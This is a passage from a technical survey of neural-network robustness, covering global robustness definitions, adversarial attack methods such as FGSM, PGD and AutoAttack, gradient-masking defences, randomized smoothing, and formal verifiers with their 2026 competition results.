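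Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that the 2024 condition is often too strict. Suppose that a slight change to an input changes the network's answer from "dog" at 95% confidence to "cat" at 60%. If the system passes every answer below 80% to a person, nobody will act on the wrong answer. Their weaker condition counts a change of class as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. This is the earlier definition with low confidence in place of ⊥. It suits systems that set aside low-confidence answers, but a system that acts on every answer would still act on the wrong answer of "cat".

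### The smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, calculate the lowest confidence threshold that works instead of fixing one in advance. They measure confidence by the margin and look for the smallest m such that a given kind of change never alters the class of an input with a margin of at least m. For the two-pixel network and L∞ changes of up to ε, m is essentially 6ε, so with ε = 0.1 any image with a margin above 0.6 is safe.

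For real networks, the tool VHAGaR bounds m from below with actual violations and from above with proof. The task in one test was to find how large the margin for "2" must be to ensure that blackening a 3 × 3 square in the centre of an MNIST image cannot change the classification to "3". VHAGaR found the exact answer within three hours, while Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, left a gap of 86.6 between its bounds. Sampling images gave a value about a third of the true one, so anyone who relied on it would have trusted images whose classification the black square can change. Over all tests, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

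Inputs with margins smaller than m have no guarantee, and m may be larger than the margins of most realistic images. One reason is that the search covers every possible image, including noise, so an image that no camera would produce can determine m. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge this. Excluding such images would require a formal description of the meaningful ones, which generally does not exist.

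### Restricting the guarantee to typical inputs

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, learn such a description from data. They train a flow model, an invertible network that transforms a simple probability distribution into an approximation of the data distribution. The model gives the highest-density region that contains a chosen share of the distribution, such as 90%. Existing tools can search this region because it corresponds to a simple ball in the model's own coordinates. In their example, they required a classifier to be confident whenever it labels an image 0 or 9. An ordinary verifier returned meaningless noise as counterexamples, whereas the restricted search returned images from within the data distribution, which are more useful for finding real weaknesses.

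The guarantee depends on how accurately the flow model has learned the input distribution. If the model wrongly assigns low probability to a real kind of input, the proof may not cover it. The region also excludes, by design, inputs that really are rare. The restriction does not remove borders between classes. The region is connected because it is the continuous image of a ball, so if it contains both 0s and 9s, the impossibility argument applies inside it.

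In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues draw two inputs at random from a learned distribution and require the Lipschitz inequality to hold with high probability, given that the inputs are close. This is easier to meet than a bound for all pairs, but it allows exceptions. Network C, with its narrow spike, has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but at least 99.5% of random pairs within 0.1 of each other satisfy the inequality with a constant of 5.

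### One run or two

A single run of the network can reveal a violation of local safety, because the label y is known and any x in the ball with an output too far from y is a counterexample. The same is true of standard robustness once f(x̂) has been calculated, since that value is then fixed. A counterexample to a sensitivity bound is always a pair of inputs, because an output of 0.8, for example, is a problem only if a nearby input gets an output such as 0.2.

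Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a *hyperproperty*. Mangal and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz bound is one even when it covers only a small region. Whether a requirement is local and whether it compares runs are separate matters:

| | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Around given inputs | Local safety, standard robustness | Local Lipschitz constant |
| All inputs in the domain | Fixed output range | Sensitivity bound, global robustness |

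Most verifiers handle requirements on one run. *Self-composition* turns a comparison of two runs into such a requirement by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one:

g(a, b) = (f(a), f(b)).

Two copies of the two-pixel network form one network with four inputs, four ReLU units and four outputs. The precondition is that the inputs a and b lie within ε of each other, and the postcondition is that the two halves of the output lie within δ of each other. The method comes from the analysis of ordinary programs. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) describes it as the first way to verify hyperproperties there. Wurm also uses it for standard robustness, fixing the first copy's input at x̂.

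Boetius and Leue build the conditions into the network as well. A few layers added before the network take an input x and a shift of at most ε per entry, and output both x and the shifted input. A few layers added after it compute δ minus the largest difference between the network's two outputs. ReLU units can do both computations exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The verifier then only has to prove that the final output, a single number, is never negative.

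Checking the requirement for all inputs is harder than checking it at training points. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and two copies have up to 10¹⁸⁰. Analysing the copies separately takes less computation but loses the link between them. For example, each copy of network A has outputs from 0 to 1, so a separate analysis allows a difference of 1, even though the outputs for inputs within 0.1 of each other never differ by more than 0.5. Recent tools therefore also track the difference between the copies from layer to layer.

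### Global proofs in 2026

TwoSafe, a 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, works this way. They report that the 2024 method handled at most 15 ReLU units. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved robustness within two hours. A lower threshold is a stronger result because the guarantee covers more inputs.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Threshold, one input confident | Threshold, both confident |
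|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The activity network's result covers its whole input range, from −1 to 1 in all 561 dimensions, but an ε of 0.001 is only 0.05% of that range. With an ε of 0.01, most attempts ran out of time or memory, and at a threshold of 0.6 TwoSafe found two nearby inputs that were both above the threshold but had different classes. The ACAS Xu proof covers only part of the domain. For example, one input is confined to values between 0.45 and 0.5.

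Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested sensitivity bounds on single scores. Of 817 problems, an existing tool solved 115 and their own tool, SABRE, solved another 204, leaving 61% unsolved. For the image networks, the "global" domain was a box around one seed image, with a radius of at most 12/256, or about 0.047. For MNIST, the largest such box fills at most 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ of the cube's volume, which is less than any ball of radius 0.1 around a training image fills.

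## Evidence from sampling and from searching for violations

So far, proofs that cover all inputs work only for small networks or small regions, but anyone who can run a network can look for counterexamples. They can check inputs drawn at random from an ε-ball, or, if they have the network's weights, use them to search in the direction of a violation. If neither method finds a violation, the requirement may hold, or the search may have been too weak.

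### The first searches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image x̂ that makes a network give it a different label:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ over all images x that the network assigns to the chosen wrong class.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that this problem can be very difficult to solve directly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a sum,

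c · ‖x − x̂‖² + loss(x),

where the loss is low if the network gives x the chosen wrong class, and c sets how heavily distance counts. They tried different values of c to find the one that gave the smallest successful change.

The search succeeded for every image tried. Digit classifiers with a test error of about 1.6% misclassified all of the altered images, but made no errors on images with random noise that was larger than the alterations. On ImageNet, people could not distinguish the altered photographs from the originals. Networks with different designs or training images often misclassified the same altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

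### Following the slope

Solving an optimisation problem for each image was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). Training follows the slope of the loss to adjust the weights. FGSM keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

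x = x̂ + ε · sign(∇loss(x̂, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel (+1, −1 or 0). For the two-pixel network and the image (0.7, 0.3) with the label "left", the loss rises if the left pixel gets darker and the right one lighter. With ε = 0.25, FGSM gives (0.45, 0.55), which the network classifies as "right". The step finds the worst image in the ball because the difference between this network's scores is a linear function of the pixels. For most networks, the step only approximates the worst image.

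Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the method's success to the number of pixels. Suppose a unit adds up 784 pixels with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If each pixel instead changes by 0.25 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically changes by only 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35. The first change has 28 times the typical effect of the second, although both have the same L∞ size.

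FGSM with ε = 0.25 made an MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

A curved loss can mislead a single long step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard search, takes many short ones:

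1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Move each pixel a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the edge of the ball. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually between 7 and 100 times.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

The same steps can test local safety directly if the distance between f(x) and the label y replaces the loss. To test a sensitivity bound, the search moves two inputs to increase the distance between their outputs.

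Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images that PGD had altered, and then attacked it with ε = 0.3. The more thorough the search, the lower the accuracy:

| Search | Accuracy on the altered images |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

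For comparison, the same design with ordinary training had 99.2% accuracy on the original images and 6.4% after FGSM.

Researchers call such figures *robust accuracy*, but strictly that term means the share of held-out examples for which the network predicts the correct class throughout the ε-ball. A search gives only an upper bound on this share, because it may miss counterexamples. Even with a perfect search, robust accuracy can differ from local safety, because it is measured on held-out images rather than training pairs.

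### Why a failed search proves nothing

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD rarely misses points with a much higher loss than it finds. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were all similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

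Network C has such a point, the narrow spike at x = 0.25. Neither FGSM nor PGD moves from the training input 0.2, because the slope there is zero. A random start has a 1% chance of landing on the spike's sides, where the slope is nonzero. Even then, a step longer than 0.002 jumps over the spike.

The calculated slope can also become zero without any change to the network's answers. If we multiply the two-pixel network's scores by 100, the image (0.7, 0.3) gets scores of 120 and 0. Softmax then gives "right" a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This makes the calculated slope of the loss zero too, so FGSM fails, although the border between the classes has not moved.

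*Defensive distillation*, a training method that had stopped earlier attacks, worked in much the same way. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that avoid the problem, and these succeeded on 100% of the images.

More such defences followed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed, but not proven, to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven of the nine relied on making the slope useless. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping their changes to the images within the limits the defenders had set.

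The seven defences hid the slope in three ways, and each needed its own remedy:

- Some included a step with no usable slope. Rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth before it enters the network is a simple example, since almost every tiny change to a pixel then has no effect. The attack runs the network with the rounding in place but calculates the slope as if the rounding were not there. This works because rounding hardly changes the image.
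- Some altered the image at random before classifying it, so the slope was different each time. The attack averages the slope over many random alterations.
- Some ran the image through a long chain of computations, in which the slope shrank to almost nothing or grew without limit. The attack rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is hiding the slope. A single-step attack can do better than one with many steps, and attacks without access to the weights can do better than attacks with it. An attack allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the search is at fault. Random sampling can also find violations that a slope-based search misses, as in Network C, where random draws sometimes hit the spike but a search from the training input never does.

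### Standard attacks and RobustBench

A weak attack makes any network look robust, so researchers agreed on a common test, *AutoAttack*. It combines four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses only the network's outputs, and has no settings for the defender to choose. Accuracy under AutoAttack can be much lower than under PGD. For one training method on CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In another experiment from the same paper, a network trained on FGSM images had 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack with a radius of 12/255.

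RobustBench, a public ranking, applies AutoAttack to networks from many research groups. Its main category is CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, may therefore change by at most 8. The table shows some of the entries in the spring of 2026:

| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
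| The same type of network with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The networks in the first and last rows have similar accuracy on unaltered images, with the ordinary network slightly higher. Under attack, the ordinary network classifies none of the images correctly, while the other still classifies almost three quarters of them correctly.

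AutoAttack can also miss violations. MeanSparse is an operation that its designers added to an existing robust network, and under AutoAttack the modified network seems to be 1.6 points ahead of the leader. An attack that replaces the operation with a smoother one when calculating the slope, as Athalye and colleagues did for rounding, shows it to be 0.6 points behind. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25% with this attack, and the apparent lead again disappears. In *RobustBench*, the paper about the ranking, the organisers invite other researchers to submit such adapted attacks, so that new defences don't just become good at resisting AutoAttack.

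Progress at the top of this ranking seems to have stalled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 robust networks in the main category, and none is newer than 2024. Bunzel compares networks by their AutoAttack scores and therefore names the MeanSparse network as the most robust. Under the best known attacks, the most robust is the first network in the table, at 73.71%.

These figures have two sources of error. The choice of test images can make them too high or too low, by about 0.9 points for a robust accuracy near 74% on 10,000 images. An incomplete search for violations can only make them too high. For one small network, RobustBench lists both an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy on these images lies between the two. But this network classifies only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly. The ranking lists no such proof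 for the leading networks, and their true robust accuracy could be much lower than the listed figures.

### What random draws can establish

Random sampling doesn't depend on a slope, and it comes with an exact statistical guarantee. Suppose that a share q of a ball violates the requirement. The probability that n independent, uniform draws all miss the violations is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 10,000 uniform random draws from the ball find no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that violations fill at most about 0.03% of it. If they filled more, the chance of finding none would be below 5%. In general, the limit for n draws is about 3/n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many draws.

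On network C, each draw from the ball around 0.2 has a 0.5% chance of finding a violation. A hundred draws find no violation about 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 600 draws. With a single input, 600 draws take almost no compute, and sampling is clearly better here than following the slope from the centre.

Sampling becomes much weaker when a network has many inputs. Suppose a network misclassifies an image only if 50 particular pixels are all darker than in the original. If each pixel is equally likely to get darker or lighter, only one draw in 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, is a violation. FGSM could darken all 50 pixels in a single step. The limit of 0.03% also allows a vast number of violations. An MNIST ball with just two values per pixel contains 10²³⁶ images, and 0.03% of them is 3 × 10²³².

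Casadio and colleagues use three measures. Constraint satisfaction can never be higher than the other two, because neither an attack nor a random draw can find a violation that doesn't exist. Constraint security, which depends on an attack, can be higher or lower than constraint accuracy, which depends on random draws. Constraint accuracy was lower than constraint security on network C, but it is usually higher on images.

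Casadio and colleagues tested networks on photographs of clothing and German traffic signs, with ε = 0.1. Random sampling gave a constraint accuracy of 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, although PGD found violations of both. For networks with ordinary training and 30 units in the first layer instead of 100, a verifier confirmed standard robustness for only 0.5% of the clothing images it checked and none of the traffic signs. The researchers call the sampling results deceptive and leave them out of their detailed comparison. They recommend constraint security for adjusting the training, because it takes less computation than constraint satisfaction and shows finer differences. They recommend constraint satisfaction for the final check.

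### Probabilistic robustness

Not everyone thinks that rare exceptions matter. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that if nobody is trying to fool the network, a violation at a very unlikely input may be acceptable. They propose *probabilistic robustness* as the requirement for such settings:

P( ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖, given that ‖a − b‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − γ,

where a and b are random draws from the input distribution D and γ is the share of exceptions that the user accepts.

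Plain sampling is inefficient if γ is very small, because most sampled pairs are not violations. Mangal and colleagues propose an algorithm that first puts two copies of the network side by side and calculates a region certain to contain every violating pair, along with some harmless ones. It then samples only within that region and weights the results by how likely each part of the region is under D. If the weighted share of violations is at most γ, the network passes. This share is an estimate, so it has sampling error. The paper reports no experiments with the algorithm.

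The definition is hard to apply to images because two independent draws are almost never close together. Photographs of two different cats, for example, differ greatly in many pixels. The condition ‖a − b‖ ≤ ε therefore selects very rare pairs, and the network's behavior on them may have little to do with its behavior on a slightly noisy copy of one photograph.

A simpler version fixes an image and measures the share of random changes that leave its class the same, as constraint accuracy does. *PRBench* (2025) is a standard benchmark for comparing training methods by probabilistic robustness. The result depends on which changes count as likely. Uniform draws from a ball change every pixel independently, whereas a dirty lens or a change in lighting affects many neighbouring pixels together. Probabilistic robustness is therefore useful evidence about the kind of noise tested, but weak evidence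 about safety against an attacker, who will search for the changes that do alter the class.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a claim about every input in a ball if the sampling is part of the classifier. In *randomized smoothing*, the system makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the class it predicts most often. Brau and colleagues point out that this works with any network because the method needs only the network's predictions.

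Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy of x̂ the winning class, and suppose that p is above one half. The class of the smoothed system then stays the same for all inputs within an L2 distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p of at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so r is about 0.64.

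The formula comes from the worst network compatible with p. In this network, the winning class lies on one side of a flat border, and the input moves straight towards that border. No other network with the same p can lose votes faster, so after a move of length d the winning class has a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, this bound is about 75% at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64. The radius therefore holds without any knowledge of the weights.

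The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to the original network. With σ = 0.05, only about 0.5% of noisy copies of the input 0.2 land where the spike makes network C return the wrong class. This gives a radius of about 0.13, so the smoothed system returns class 0 throughout the ball of radius 0.1, including at x = 0.25, where C is wrong. Even there, the noisy copies that land on either side of the spike outnumber the few that land on it.

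In practice p is unknown and must be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Brau and colleagues count this as a drawback of the method, along with the computation it requires. If the network assigns the same class to all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.37. If it does so for 10,000 copies, the radius increases only to 1.72, and every input takes ten times as much computation.

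More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, the noise on an MNIST image has an L2 length of about 14, more than twenty times the radius of 0.64 in the example. The radius is also modest in L∞ terms. If all 784 pixels change by the same amount, that amount can be at most 0.64/28, or about 0.023, for the image to stay within the radius.

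## Proofs about a particular trained network

Once training has fixed a network's weights, the network is a system of equations that link its inputs to its outputs. A program called a *solver* can use these equations to determine whether any input in a region makes the network violate a requirement. The solver covers every input in the region, which a gradient-based search does not. Its result also applies to the trained network itself, whereas randomized smoothing gives a result about a smoothed version of it.

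### From a requirement to a query

A *verifier*, a tool that checks requirements on networks, gives the solver three sets of conditions:

- the equations of the network
- the limits on the input, such as a ball around x̂
- the opposite of the requirement

Any solution to these conditions contains an input on which the network violates the requirement. If no solution exists, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the network meets the requirement. If the solver finds a solution, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once on that input.

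The difficulty lies in the ReLU units. A unit with input z and output h meets one of two sets of linear conditions:

z ≤ 0 and h = 0 (the unit is off), or z ≥ 0 and h = z (the unit is on).

Take network C, with its narrow spike at x = 0.25, and the training pair (0.2, 0). To test local safety with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the solver looks for a violation between 0.1 and 0.3. The two units that C shares with network A are off throughout this range, so only the spike's three units remain:

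0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.3

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.249), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.25), h₃ = ReLU(x − 0.251)

y = 1000 · (h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃)

y > 0.5 or y < −0.5

Three units have eight on/off combinations, but only four can occur here, because the units switch on one after another as x grows. Each combination gives one linear piece:

| Range of x | Units that are on | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.249 | none | 0 |
| 0.249 to 0.25 | h₁ | 1000x − 249 |
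| 0.25 to 0.251 | h₁ and h₂ | 251 − 1000x |
| 0.251 to 0.3 | all three | 0 |

Within a piece, every condition is linear, and standard methods solve such problems quickly. The solutions are all the x values between 0.2495 and 0.2505, which lie in the two inner pieces. A solver that looks for the worst violation returns x = 0.25, where y = 1. A narrower spike would be harder to find with random tests, but the solver would still have only four pieces to check.

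The same query for network A is unsatisfiable, because both its units are off and y is 0 throughout the ball. This proves that A meets the requirement around 0.2.

### The experiments of 2010 and 2012

The network in Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 robot-arm study had six inputs, three hidden units and one output. Its hidden units used a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, and no solver could handle that function exactly. Pulina and Tacchella therefore covered the curve with small boxes and gave this approximation to a solver called HYSAT. If no output of the approximation could leave the permitted range, no output of the real network could either. If HYSAT found a violation, they ran the real network on the input that caused it. If the real network's output was in range, the violation was a false alarm, and they tried again with smaller boxes.

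They proved in about six seconds that the predictions always stay between −0.575 and 0.575 metres. They found a real violation of a 0.55-metre limit, so the proven range could hardly be tighter, although it is 64% wider than the range of the training labels. More precise checks took much longer, even though the network had only three hidden units. With a limit of 0.65, HYSAT needed 0.13 seconds for the coarsest boxes, 30 seconds for boxes a tenth as wide and about 27 hours for boxes a hundredth as wide.

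The false alarms were useful for training. Pulina and Tacchella added one to the training data, with the correct position from a simulator, and retrained the network. After two such rounds, they could prove a bound of 0.355 metres. In some cases, though, adding a single example and retraining made an earlier bound unprovable. Because a proof holds only for one set of weights, the network needs a new proof after any further training.

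*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, a blog post about the 2010 paper, points out that an engineer can enforce an output range without a proof by clipping values outside it. The 2012 follow-up addressed local safety, which clipping does not ensure. It also used a harder test case, a network that predicted the forces and torques in a robot arm from the positions and velocities of the joints.

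### Reluplex and the worst case

A solver that tries every on/off combination of n units may have to check 2ⁿ cases. Reluplex, the 2017 solver, postpones choosing between on and off. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions, and lets its trial values for z and h temporarily break the rule h = ReLU(z). It then repairs the broken pairs one at a time, and considers "on" and "off" separately only for units that it has to repair repeatedly. Its successor Marabou can also add up the amounts by which all the pairs break the rule and try to reduce the total to zero, at which point the trial values are a solution.

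No such method is likely to be fast on every network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the Reluplex paper proved the problem *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. The proof translates 3-SAT, a hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true/false values that make every clause true.

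A simple version of the translation writes true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 if it is true. For an input v between 0 and 1, the expression v − ReLU(2v − 1) is zero only if v is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of these terms over all clauses and inputs, which is zero only when the inputs solve the 3-SAT problem. A solver that can determine whether the output ever reaches zero can therefore also solve 3-SAT.

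Therefore, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can answer all such queries in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This result concerns the worst case, and queries about trained networks can be much easier. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, whereas a proof that none exists may be extremely long.

### Bound propagation

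*Bound propagation* avoids the search through combinations. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. In network C's ball around 0.2, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.051, h₂ between 0 and 0.05, and h₃ between 0 and 0.049. Combining the extremes puts y between −100 and 100, although y actually stays between 0 and 1. The calculated interval for y is so wide because the method doesn't account for all three units depending on the same x.

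*CROWN*, a more precise method, keeps track of this dependence. If a unit's input z can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, CROWN encloses the unit between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The bounds on the output are then linear functions of x, and terms from different units can cancel. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts λ for each unit to make the bounds as tight as possible. For network C, the best value is 0.25, and it puts y between −75 and 75.

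Both methods are *sound*, meaning that any requirement they prove is true. They are also fast, because they need only a few passes through the network. But they are *incomplete*, meaning that the result is "unknown" if the bounds are too wide. For C, neither method can even prove that y stays below 2.

### Branch and bound

The best current tools combine bound propagation with splitting. If the bounds are inconclusive, a *branch-and-bound* verifier picks a unit, splits the problem into the cases where that unit is on and off, and recalculates the bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

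For network C, one split is enough to prove that y stays below 2. If h₂ is off, x is at most 0.25, h₃ is also off, and the linear bounds put y between 0 and 1. If h₂ is on, h₁ is also on, and the bounds are again 0 and 1. The proof checks two cases instead of the four pieces, and in a large network the saving can be very large. These bounds do not prove the stricter limit of 0.5, and running the network at x = 0.25, where the bound reaches 1, shows that this limit is false.

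Given enough time and memory, branch and bound on single units is *complete* for ReLU networks, because a network is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off. But each split can double the number of cases, so tools estimate which split would tighten the bounds most. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, builds the on/off conditions into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once. NeuralSAT records on/off combinations it has found impossible and skips all cases that contain them.

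### The 2026 competition

Every year VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers, runs the tools on the same queries and on cloud machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the queries concern tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share is 91%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for a few of the benchmarks:

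| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
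| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries for the largest network, though some of those queries allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 of 200 queries unsolved for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers use attention, whose curved functions are hard to enclose between straight lines. The share of queries solved also depends on how contributors chose the queries. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, contributors left out images for which simple bound propagation already gives a proof.

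One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting adds. It runs a PGD search, then bound propagation, and stops without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where the original queries took up to several days and some never finished, three tools now solve all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

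Time limits can also distort comparisons between networks. *Certified accuracy* is a proved lower bound on robust accuracy: the share of held-out images for which a verifier has proved that the network gives the right class throughout the ball. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each image. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 2/255:

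| Network | Held-out accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The wider network has higher held-out accuracy but lower certified accuracy. It could still have higher robust accuracy, depending on the unsolved images, so its lower certified accuracy may only mean that it is harder to analyse.

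Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work of α,β-CROWN over two GPUs. Dividing the calculations for one very wide layer cut the memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but for deeper networks this method made the bounds much looser. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% for wide networks. Dividing the weights saved no memory in branch and bound, where the tool stores values of λ for many units in many cases at once. In one network that classifies digits, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the λ values about 1.5 gigabytes.

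### Why sensitivity bounds cost more

Queries about local safety and standard robustness compare each output with a known value. The input stays in a small ball, where many units are always on or always off and so need no splitting. A sensitivity bound compares two unknown outputs whose inputs range over the whole domain, where fewer units are fixed in this way.

In Network C, for example, three of the five units can switch over the ball around 0.2, which gives four linear pieces. All five can switch over the whole interval from 0 to 1, which gives six. A sensitivity query needs two copies of the network, so there are up to 36 pairs of pieces. Many of these pairs are too far apart to matter, but a solver still has to rule them out.

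Tools reduce the computation needed by tracking the differences between corresponding units in the two copies. A linear layer multiplies these differences by its weights, and its biases cancel. A ReLU can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, splits the problem into cases by the sign of such a difference instead of by the state of a single unit.

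Network A shows why this helps. For inputs within 0.1 of each other, the inputs to its two units differ by at most 0.5. If each difference after the ReLUs could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, subtracting one from the other could give an output difference of up to 1. But both differences have the same sign. If the sign is positive, both lie between 0 and 0.5, so the output difference is at most 0.5, the true maximum. The same bound holds if the sign is negative. However, knowing the sign doesn't make a ReLU linear, so SABRE is incomplete and can run out of useful splits without reaching an answer.

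Athavale and colleagues note that tools that check a single ball of inputs can handle networks with thousands of units, far more than any tool for the kind of global robustness they study. The competition's 94% is therefore weak evidence about sensitivity bounds. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a requirement that compares two runs of a network.

### One ball at a time

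Most verifiers prove local safety for one ball at a time. If each ball took 100 seconds, checking all 60,000 MNIST training images would take 69 days on one machine, and the developers would have to start again after retraining. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* addresses this problem by verifying balls in groups.

### Errors in the verifiers

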